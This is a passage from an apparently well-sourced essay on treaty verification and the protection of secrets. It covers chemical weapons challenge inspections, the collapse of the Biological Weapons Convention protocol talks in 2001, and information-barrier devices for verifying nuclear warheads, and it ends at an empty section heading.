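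The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms to enter. This method is better at finding an operation spread through a building than a small one. If inspectors may enter any five of a building's 20 rooms, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding a weapons laboratory that occupies one room, and about a 60 per cent chance if it occupies three. The host keeps 15 rooms closed but cannot know in advance which five it will have to open.

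The host is also protected by having time to prepare. It may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, but it can then dispute the site's boundary and delay entry for up to 108 hours after they arrive. That gives it as much as five days to remove what it wants to hide. Meanwhile the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles under managed access, and sample air, soil and waste water around the edge of the site. They may not search people or private cars as they leave, so someone could easily carry out a notebook but not a production line. Even a thorough clean-up might leave chemical traces.

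No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK National Authority. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), a long review of the organisation's work from March 2026, does not mention one. It describes serious allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, which the states concerned were discussing through the Council. The Director-General explained that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

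Governments have found quieter ways to settle many problems than a challenge inspection, ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance (UNIDIR, 2023). A challenge is also risky for the accuser, which has to present the information behind its suspicion and may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, and the accuser cannot easily tell whether that is true or whether managed access hid the evidence. Decades without a challenge have probably made the first one look like a bigger step. Greengarden (2020) called it "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

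### American limits on samples and inspections

The treaty allows a host country to take account of its constitutional limits on searches, but the United States went further. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the country go to a foreign laboratory. A 1998 act let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows a host only to restrict access for that reason, not to turn inspectors away. The government did not propose detailed rules on sampling and inspections until July 1999 (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999).

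The OPCW normally sends disputed samples to at least two independent laboratories from an approved list. In May 2014 the list that Gregg presented had 21 laboratories. Two of them, at Livermore and Edgewood, were in the United States, and both worked for the American government. Because of the ban on exporting samples, these two laboratories would do the final analysis if inspectors suspected the United States of a violation. The ban protects American secrets well, but it would give other countries little reason to believe a negative result.

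It may never have affected an actual case. S&TR (2003), the Livermore laboratory's magazine, reported that in the six years after the treaty took effect, the approved laboratories had received only test and exercise samples.

### Leaks and an attempted intrusion

There seems to be no public case of an OPCW inspector selling a company's secrets or giving them to a government. Such a case could have remained confidential, so the lack of public cases is only modest evidence that the rules work.

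The best-known leak involved internal documents about the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The documents concerned the evidence for the attack, not trade secrets, but the case showed that people can deliberately leak information despite secrecy agreements.

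The annex offers even less protection against outsiders. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that in April it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a hired car. Russia denied that they were spying. The OPCW was then examining the Douma attack and the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, so those investigations were a more likely target than industrial data. But the organisation also holds declarations from chemical plants around the world. Leaving plans at the plant and erasing computers before departure offer some protection, because they leave less for hackers to steal in The Hague.

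### Have the protections weakened detection?

The restricted library has probably weakened detection somewhat, because inspectors are less able to notice a new or unlisted compound. This seems a reasonable trade-off for routine inspections, since few of them include sampling and a company would take a large risk by making weapons in a plant that inspectors were entitled to visit.

Syria is the most serious known failure of the system, and trade secrets had little to do with it. The former government joined the convention in 2013 but lied in its declarations, leaving out much of its chemical weapons programme. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding questions, and more than 100 sites might have been involved. In August 2026 its teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing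 Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. A challenge inspection might have exposed some of this earlier, but only if the accuser had known which site to name. Nobody requested one, so the case doesn't show whether managed access would have helped the government hide its weapons.

A shortage of money may now limit detection more than confidentiality does. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a budget that would restore industrial inspections to 241 a year in 2027. But *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. A shortfall had also forced the OPCW to cut inspections in 2001, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments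 and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

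## Secrecy and the collapse of the biological weapons protocol in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. It also bans weapons designed to spread them. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers germs that nobody has yet discovered. For the same reason, an inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would not know whether the host had broken the treaty.

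The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Members have also agreed to exchange information about their laboratories, but the exchange is voluntary and the results are patchy. In the early 1990s the world learned that the Soviet Union and Iraq had both run large germ weapons programmes. These revelations built support for a stronger treaty (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a legally binding addition, or protocol, and talks began the next year. About 55 states took part, and any of them could block agreement.

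### The chairman's text

By 2001 the draft was more than 300 pages long and full of disputed passages in brackets. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a shorter compromise text. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes the main parts of the compromise and defends it against American criticism.

Each state would have had to declare the sites that mattered most, such as biodefence centres, high-containment laboratories, places that worked with listed germs, and certain production plants. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. The declarations would have contained no confidential business information.

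Staff of a new international organisation would then have visited declared sites chosen at random. Each visit would have lasted at most two days and involved at most four visitors, and no country would have received more than seven visits a year. Pearson and colleagues assume that 3.6 per cent of 2,500 declared sites worldwide would be visited each year. That makes 90 visits a year, or one per site every 28 years on average.

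If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation could ask about it in writing, then call a meeting, and finally send a team to clarify the matter. The text also allowed investigations of suspected violations, either at a facility or in an area where someone might have used a biological weapon.

The draft protocol would have let host states protect secrets during visits through managed access, as the chemical weapons treaty does. It also affirmed every state's right to do biodefence research. At American request, it would have required states to list smaller biodefence sites but give few details about them, and those sites would have received no follow-up.

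On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 states said this text should be the basis for adopting a protocol. On 25 July the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he mainly argued that the protocol would not catch violators and would endanger biodefence secrets, business secrets and export controls.

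### Would visits have caught anyone?

Mahley argued that almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. States would declare only a few of their sites, and the organisation would visit only a few of those. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to be making weapons. He said the American government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even they would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

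Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 100 of them and receives seven random visits a year, all to declared sites. A violator that picked a site blindly would have a 0.07 per cent chance of a random visit in any year, and one that deliberately used an undeclared site would have no chance.

Pearson and colleagues reply that the declared sites would be the most relevant ones, not a random selection. A government that misused them would always risk being exposed by a visit or an inconsistency in its paperwork. They also accuse the United States of comparing the protocol with perfect verification when the real alternative was a treaty with no verification.

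The value of the visits would have depended on how much a violator would lose by avoiding declared sites. Ward thinks it would lose little. A few kilograms of germs can be enough for a devastating attack, and equipment that fits in one room can produce them. A state does not need a stockpile, since it can take over a legitimate plant and grow large quantities within days. If Ward is correct, Mahley was probably right that random visits would rarely catch a determined violator.

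His claim about the most intrusive inspections is less convincing. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work and obstructed them, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen parts of an offensive programme. However, they had help that random visitors would lack, because a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the transcript of his meeting with reporters the same day, Mahley said that investigations aimed at particular suspicions might have some value, but he did not think they could be effective within this protocol.

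The return visit showed that a country with nothing to hide may gain little from opening its sites. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured American sites, including the army's former biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick. One member, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he saw no sign of an American biological weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that one existed.

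### Biodefence secrets

A biodefence laboratory studies how germs could harm a country's own people. Its records may show which diseases the country has no vaccine for, or which detectors fail, and an attacker could use this to choose a weapon. Mahley said the United States had the most to lose because it had the most extensive biodefence programme of any state in the talks. He also thought that letting states leave some biodefence work out of their declarations would allow a violator to hide weapons work there, but that making them declare everything would create a "truly unbearable" risk to secrets.

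Pearson and colleagues answer that the text did not require anyone to reveal vulnerabilities or national security information. Other states with biodefence programmes had raised no such objection. They add that the United States had itself demanded the exclusions that Mahley now called a loophole, and that it already published more about its biodefence work than any other country.

That last argument rested on what the United States had made public. On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had bought ordinary commercial equipment and set up a small germ factory in Nevada, where it made harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American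 vaccine worked against it.

According to the newspaper, administration officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. This is the best evidence that secrecy influenced the decision, because the officials linked the refusal to actual projects. It doesn't show what they feared. The result of the vaccine test would have been a legitimate military secret. But a working bomblet is hard to tell from a weapon, and some arms control specialists thought building one broke the convention. The United States may have wanted to avoid explaining the projects as much as to protect what it learned from them.

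The Nevada factory also supports Mahley's first claim, since it showed that a small team could build a germ production plant from commercially available goods.

### What a visitor could take from a fermentation plant

Many drug and vaccine makers grow microbes in large steel tanks called fermenters. A company may spend years breeding or engineering a *strain*, a variety of microbe that makes more of the product than its relatives do. It feeds the strain a particular mixture of sugars, salts and other nutrients, called the *medium*. It also has to find the best process conditions, such as temperature, acidity, oxygen supply and feeding times.

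A visitor could learn much of this in an afternoon. Warehouse labels may reveal the medium, and a control screen may show the process conditions, a short list of numbers that a specialist could memorise. The strain is even easier to carry because it reproduces. A few living cells on a swab, or even a sleeve, may be enough to grow a new culture, and the thief does not need to understand how the company made it, whereas someone who has seen a missile still has to build one.

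Managed access could hide the labels, the screens and the strain. But Mahley also worried about facts that are harder to hide, such as the plant's layout and total capacity, from which a competitor could estimate the size of a market and the likely profit. For example, a visitor might see one 10,000-litre fermenter and learn that it produces a batch every week. If a litre typically yields 2 grams of the drug, the plant makes 20 kilograms a batch, or about a tonne a year. Mahley said that a company trying to conceal such ordinary facts would have to use the protocol's protections so heavily that it might look guilty, and it still could not be sure that visitors had inferred nothing.

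PhRMA, the trade association of the American drug industry, opposed random visits to its members' plants. It was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions, under strict conditions. Mahley told reporters it was incorrect to attribute the American decision to industry lobbying. That may be true of the final decision, but his speech repeated much of the industry's argument against random visits.

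Pearson and colleagues reply that the protocol protected business information better than the chemical weapons treaty did when that treaty was completed, and that some drug and biotechnology plants were already open to inspection under the treaty. They think American industry might have received four visits a year. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, was making about 22,000 inspections a year. This comparison shows that the visits would have been a small burden, but it is little help in judging the risk of leaks, because the agency's inspectors are American officials bound by American law, whereas the protocol's visitors would have come from many countries.

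They have better evidence in Mahley's own testimony to Congress in September 2000, ten months before the speech. He said that inspections under the chemical treaty had not compromised sensitive military or commercial information, and that he was confident of achieving the same protection under a biological protocol by the time it took effect. A new president took office between the testimony and the speech, but the commercial risks hardly changed.

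Between 1996 and 2000, governments also submitted 11 papers on practice visits, nine of them to vaccine, drug and other civilian facilities and two to biodefence sites. The hosts included Australia, Germany, Switzerland and Iran, and observers from other countries attended several of the visits. Pearson and colleagues conclude that visits of the kind in the chairman's text posed minimal risk to secrets. However, most of the governments that ran these trials wanted a protocol, and a visit by cooperative visitors is a weak test of what a spy could take. None of the 11 papers came from the United States, which could have run a harder trial with its own biotechnology experts playing industrial spies.

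American officials also had some reason to doubt that the safeguards would last. In the week of Mahley's speech, another delegation called for the final text to drop all references to confidential commercial information, because only a few advanced countries cared about it.

A genetic test that reported only whether a sample contained a listed germ could have reduced the danger of espionage by keeping the company's strain secret, much as the chemical inspectors' restricted software hides most of what is in a sample. But a negative result would mean little at a plant that could switch to anthrax within days, and a positive one might come from vaccine research. Such a device works best when its result shows whether the host has complied, and a result often can't show that when the treaty bans purposes.

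### Export controls and Ward's argument

The fourth American claim concerned export controls and had little to do with secrecy. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western governments, coordinates national controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Some developing countries considered these controls discriminatory, and one delegation had just demanded that they end once the protocol took effect. Mahley said the United States would never accept that.

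Pearson and colleagues point out that the demand he was attacking was another delegation's wish and was not in the chairman's text. The text required every member to review its laws on transfers of dangerous germs and equipment, and to strengthen them if necessary.

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the omission alone would have been enough to defeat the protocol. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and five other states had insisted in May on binding rules for exports, and Iran had said there would be no protocol until negotiators resolved the issue. Russia wanted the text to define biological weapons and set permitted quantities of germs. Ward suspects it was seeking legal cover for a continuing weapons programme. Russia and China opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds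 of national security. Ward concludes that Western governments would have had to accept a harmful protocol or abandon the negotiations.

His account is detailed, but he was defending a government he had served. He also acknowledges that in the chemical weapons talks, China and other objectors had similarly held out, won further concessions and then agreed, though he thinks the dissatisfaction was deeper this time. The speeches of July 2001 suggest some movement toward agreement. If more than 50 of about 55 participants accepted the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, they probably included most of the nine states that had insisted on export rules in May. That did not commit them to signing it, and one refusal would have prevented agreement. The talks might well have failed even without the American decision, but nobody can know, because that decision ended them.

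Secrecy was therefore one cause of the collapse, but probably not a sufficient one. On Mahley's reasoning, the United States would have refused even if nothing could leak during a visit, because it expected the visits to find nothing and feared the protocol would weaken its export controls. Four years earlier it had ratified the chemical weapons treaty, which carried similar risks to business secrets, and chemical inspections seemed more likely to work. The United States expected so little benefit from the protocol that even a modest risk to secrets could outweigh it.

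Military secrets seem to have mattered more than commercial ones. The United States had worked to narrow the declarations on biodefence, and in February 2001 it proposed letting hosts refuse to give samples to investigators. According to Ward, factions within the American government fought over the protocol from 1995 to 2000, and in 1998 the United States joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. The same secrets existed then, but the Clinton administration thought the protocol might deter some violations even if it could not reliably detect them.

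### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The members did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. At a session in August 2025, many delegations supported a separate group on verification that would meet for 20 days a year, according to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025). Some also suggested new practice visits, which could provide evidence about the detection of violations and leaks of confidential information.

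In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a real change in a government that had long resisted such proposals, but found no further action by December. He also reports that no expert expects AI alone to solve the verification problem. Software might help find suspicious patterns in public records, but it would not resolve a host's objection to letting anyone see inside its laboratories.

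CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus by February 2026 that the convention's 2027 review conference should create the group on verification. Members disagreed about what the group should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted it to cover more of the convention, in some cases including the promise of scientific cooperation.

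In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on almost all the points the new group might discuss and had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole report. Export controls remained deeply contested, as they had been in 2001, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

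The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a single state can still block the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". If the report passes and the 2027 conference adopts it, members will begin another round of talks about verification, but they will not have committed to admitting inspectors.

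## Electronic information barriers for nuclear warheads

A treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads would need a way to confirm that a declared warhead is real, which the American and Soviet missile treaties did without. The host would present a sealed container, declare that it held a warhead or the core of one, and claim credit for dismantling it. If the container held something else, the host could keep the real warhead. According to Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects were not nuclear, and never measured a warhead. The neutron counters used under the INF Treaty did detect radiation from warheads, but only to distinguish a missile with one warhead from a missile with three.

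In the 1990s the United States and Russia began planning closer checks. According to Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material transparency initiatives*, technical solutions became more important late in the decade, when it was clear that neither state would exchange classified technical information. Both countries' weapons laboratories worked on the *information barrier*, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer, often yes or no. The barrier records the secret measurements, so both sides have to trust what happens inside it.

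### What a warhead's radiation reveals

The core of a typical warhead, called the *pit*, contains plutonium. Most of it is the isotope plutonium-239, with a few per cent of plutonium-240. Plutonium from power reactors has a higher share of plutonium-240, about one part to every four of plutonium-239. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, and a detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum with a peak at each energy. An analyst can calculate the ratio of the isotopes from the heights of the peaks, which helps to identify weapons material.

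The same data can reveal the design. In *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, Haugstad (2012) worked out what an observer could learn from a bare pit. Plutonium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, and at one useful energy only those from about the outer two millimetres escape. Their number depends on the pit's surface area, which gives its radius. Neutrons escape from the whole pit, and nearly all come from plutonium-240, so the neutron count and the isotope ratio give the total mass. If the pit is a hollow sphere, its radius and mass give the thickness of the shell.

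A complete weapon is harder to measure because the layers around the pit weaken the gamma rays. In Haugstad's examples of modern designs, the layers weaken them by a factor of a hundred thousand to ten billion, depending on the metal in one layer. The host is unlikely to tell inspectors what the layers are, so Haugstad concludes that inspectors could estimate the mass from gamma rays only after the host had removed the layers.

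### One measurement from start to finish

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection while it was still in a classified form. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine called the AVNG, which technical experts from all three parties specified.

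An operator loads a container into a shielded chamber and starts the measurement with a simple switch instead of a keyboard. A germanium detector records the gamma rays while a second instrument counts the neutrons and records how often several arrive close together, as they do when a nucleus splits. The two instruments work at the same time so that secret data stay in memory as briefly as possible.

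Inside a cabinet, two simple computers turn these signals into an isotope ratio and other secret figures. Another circuit calculates the mass and compares the results with thresholds that both sides know. Only the outcome of each comparison leaves the cabinet, through a one-way connection, and appears as a green or red light. Metal shielding around the cabinets and cables blocks radio signals, which could carry a secret out or a command in.

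The computers have no hard drives. They keep their programs in read-only memory and their measurements in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the measurements.

The AVNG also has an open mode for unclassified plutonium. In this mode, inspectors can see the full spectrum and calculated figures, and check that the lights agree with them. In secure mode, nobody can attach a screen or printer.

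American laboratories built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999. According to White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012), its neutron computer was an ordinary Windows desktop, and nobody certified or authenticated the system. This prototype and the next developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes. During a real inspection, inspectors might take an unexplained shutdown caused by such a fault for an attempt to avoid a red light.

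### Setting the thresholds

An *attribute* is an agreed property that an item must show, such as a plutonium mass above a threshold. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, explains how American scientists chose the attributes for a demonstration to Russian officials. Each attribute had to distinguish weapon parts from other plutonium, be measurable in a reasonable time, and be something the two governments could discuss without revealing secrets. The scientists dropped gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal, because their detectors could not find it reliably.

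The isotope threshold was partly a diplomatic choice. Russia treated its definition of weapons-grade plutonium as sensitive, so the Americans avoided citing any definition and required less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. A short measurement could be wrong by about 10 per cent, but the threshold was far enough from both American weapons plutonium and reactor plutonium that this error did not matter. They set the mass threshold at 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much. The other attributes were the presence of plutonium, its age, the absence of plutonium oxide, and a roughly symmetrical shape.

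The demonstration took place at Los Alamos in August 2000. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium items in open mode, then switched to secure mode and measured a pit from a real weapon. The lights confirmed that it had the declared characteristics, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. The Russians then chose one of the unclassified items to be remeasured in secure mode, to see whether the lights would be the same as before. The Americans also showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down.

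American officials had certified the machine for use on the pit, which is good evidence that a barrier can satisfy a host's security rules. The Russian visitors had much less reason to trust the lights. White describes the documentation as thorough enough for Russian authentication, but the visitors did not take the machine apart or test it in their own laboratory.

Russia's VNIIEF weapons laboratory in Sarov later built the AVNG with American money and demonstrated it in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, give the three attributes as plutonium present, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. With these thresholds, the test sources should have produced the following lights:

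| Test source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

For the largest source, the calculation inside the barrier goes roughly as follows. The neutron count corresponds to about 231 grams of plutonium-240. The gamma-ray spectrum shows that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6 per cent of the plutonium, so the total is 231 ÷ 0.066, or 3,500 grams. Because this exceeds the 2,000-gram threshold, the light turns green. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2,000 grams of plutonium, but not how much more.

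The Russians also measured an "imitator", which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report that the correct lights came on every time. They also had a more difficult source, with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, but list no measurement of it. Both values were at the thresholds, so small measurement errors would have determined which lights came on.

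### What thresholds miss and what they leak

Under the thresholds of 2000, a host could have cheated by presenting 600 grams of old weapons-grade plutonium metal in a symmetrical shape and keeping the real pit. The host would have given up 600 grams of weapons material but kept a working weapon. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, think the problem is hard to avoid because weapon designs vary so much that a range wide enough to include all of them will also include objects that are not weapons.

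Narrower thresholds would catch more fakes but reveal more about genuine warheads. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and inspectors can learn more by combining answers. If they could choose a new mass threshold for each measurement, halving the remaining range every time, ten measurements would determine a mass between 0 and 10 kilograms to within 10 grams. The parties therefore have to set the thresholds in advance and keep them unchanged.

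Reinhardt and colleagues tried to measure such leaks. In their hypothetical example, a genuine item contains caesium and one of two other radioactive materials, and the host wants to hide which one. The barrier shows "valid" if the radiation count falls within a set range. With a badly chosen range, this result could reveal nearly 0.8 of the 1 bit of information needed to identify the second material with certainty. With a narrower range, the barrier revealed very little about the material while still helping to identify genuine items.

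Their figure is for the worst case, because what an answer reveals depends on what the inspector already knows. For example, an inspector with intelligence that the container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium could tell which it was from the word "valid". A host can't know what an enemy's spies have found out, so it has to plan for the worst case.

### Templates

A *template* is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item, and the barrier reports only whether another item matches it. Each type of warhead can have its own template, and nobody outside the barrier needs to see the numbers, so the comparison can be much stricter than an attribute test. Kane and colleagues add that a template can include the dimensions of the parts inside a container. Governments could hardly negotiate an attribute for those dimensions, because any limits narrow enough to be useful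 would be secret. Kane and colleagues suspect that highly enriched uranium, the other main weapons material, is also hard to check with attributes.

*Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes a device of each kind built by Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. TRADS, which had to work on complete weapons, checked plutonium mass and isotope ratio with one portable germanium detector. Its developers tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. Seager says that TRADS confirmed its attributes with high confidence, but the mass threshold might have to be considerably lower than the real mass. This fits Haugstad's warning about the layers around a pit.

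TRIS, from 2000 and 2001, used templates. It compared spectra in 14 energy bands and allowed an uncertainty of only 1 per cent in several of them. A lump of plutonium that met a mass threshold would be unlikely to match a warhead in all 14 bands.

A template system has to keep its secret data from one inspection to the next, whereas an attribute machine can erase its data within minutes. A thief who copied a template would have a detailed measurement of a warhead, and a host that altered one could make fake warheads match it. TRIS guarded against alterations with a digital signature. The host and the inspector each entered a random number, and the device combined the two to create a private key, which signed the template. Later, the device used a matching public key to check that nobody had changed the template. Neither side could work out the private key alone, because it depended on both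 numbers.

A signature can't show that the reference item was a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy at the start, every similar dummy would pass and the genuine warheads would fail. Kane and colleagues suggest taking the reference item from weapons in the field or from those being removed from service. This is fairly convincing, because a state that put dummies on its own missiles would weaken its defences for as long as they stayed there. They also suggest measuring many supposedly identical items in a depot and deriving the template from the results. That would expose a few items that differed from the rest, but a depot full of identical dummies would pass.

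They also suggest combining the two methods, with a quick attribute check for some items and template comparisons to settle doubtful cases.

### Certification and authentication

The American inspectors at Votkinsk brought their own equipment, but Seager expected hosts to supply the radiation equipment for future warhead inspections. Using the host's equipment protects secrets better but makes it easier for the host to arrange a false answer. Certification, which reassures the host, therefore conflicts with authentication, which reassures the inspector.

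Authentication and certification are each fairly simple on their own. They are hard to combine because, according to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, both sides want the last private look at the device. An inspector who looks last could add a transmitter or a hidden memory chip, and a host who looks last could install a program that turns the light green for anything. Examining the device afterwards doesn't solve this, since a host is unlikely to let a device that has measured a warhead leave the country.

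Testing the device beforehand may not be enough either. *Trusted Processor*, written by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues from the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk with Keith Tolk of Sandia, discusses the "hidden switch", which leaves a device accurate during tests and makes it give false results in actual use. The switch needs something inside the device that can change the result and a secret signal to turn it on. The paper argues that full documentation will expose a switch in the software, but that nobody can be sure of finding one in the silicon of a modern chip.

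The AVNG's designers tried to keep any signal from reaching such a switch. One computer controlled the doors and registered whether the container was secret. A second made the measurement and received no information from the first, so the machine's mode could not trigger cheating. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes the arrangement. Shielding would block a radio signal from outside, but radiation from the container has to get in to be measured. A rigged program could therefore recognise the test sources by their spectra, or respond to a small extra source that the host had hidden in a fake.

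### Simpler machines

Many designs separate the circuits that handle secrets, called the "red" side, from the "black" side that operates the keypad and display. TRADS and TRIS each had two processors, with only limited communication between them. To check either system's case for tampering, an inspector could scan it with an electromagnetic probe in about ten minutes and compare the pattern of its welds with an earlier scan. In tests, the scans revealed filled drill holes as small as a sixteenth of an inch.

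To check the program, the inspector typed in a key, and the device used it to calculate a hash of the software. An identical processor with software known to be correct had to give the same value. But the suspect device calculates the hash itself, so with enough spare memory it could run a rigged program and calculate the hash from a clean copy.

Limiting a processor's memory and functions leaves less room for such tricks and less to inspect. But Sandia and the Russians disagreed about what counts as simple. TRIS used small commercial PC-104 computer cards, which Seager thought made inspection easier. Kryukov and colleagues, who had evaluated Sandia's processor before designing their own, rejected such cards because they required an operating system and their boards had so many layers that an inspector would need X-rays to follow the wiring. The Russians wanted two-layer boards, no operating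 system, and a short program in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one step of the processor.

They also found that the time the processor takes to analyse a spectrum can hint at which isotopes are present. Shielding would not stop this leak, so their device would always wait a fixed time before showing the result.

Another American system, built between 2005 and 2008, took nearly the opposite approach and used commercial parts wherever possible. Its designers argued that mass-produced hardware and software were well tested, and that neither government was likely to have tampered with them. White judges that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, since commercial products have many functions that an inspector would have to rule out. The system ran a version of Windows from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, whereas each computer in the 2000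 demonstration used a program small enough to fit on a floppy disk.

Old chips can reduce the fear of a built-in back door. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a detector that uses the 6502, a 1975 processor found in the Apple II home computer, and stores secret data only on punched cards. The processor's designers could not have planned to falsify a warhead inspection decades later, but the parties would still have to show that their chips really are old and that nobody has replaced or altered them. Punched cards also keep their contents without power, so the host would have to guard or destroy them.

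### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that lets the host examine the device last without giving the host full control. The two sides design the device together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The copies taken home have never measured anything secret, so the inspector can take them apart. The two sides keep any remaining copies under joint seal as spares.

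The Soviet purchase of one American neutron detector out of three was an early version of this idea, in which the host did the choosing. Suppose there are ten copies of a device, the inspector uses one and takes another home, and a careful examination always exposes a rigged device. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will certainly find out. If it rigs one, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use it. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it about a 28 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 13 per cent.

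These odds might deter a host with a lot to lose if caught. But a chip flaw that no examination can detect would defeat the method, no matter how many copies the inspector took home. Inspectors also have to guard the chosen device inside the host's building until they use it. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that people often invoke random selection without working out how to do it in practice.

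The Sarov demonstration shows how difficult that could be. The American observers sat in a conference room while the AVNG operated in a secure area, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. To confirm that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera, and asked by telephone for someone to smile and wave. They also chose which source to measure next. These were sensible precautions against an old recording, but the observers still could not tell what was happening inside the cabinets. The Russians also did not measure a secret item. For the final test in secure mode, they used an ordinary source and filled in a groove that marked its container as unclassified.

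### Building the device together

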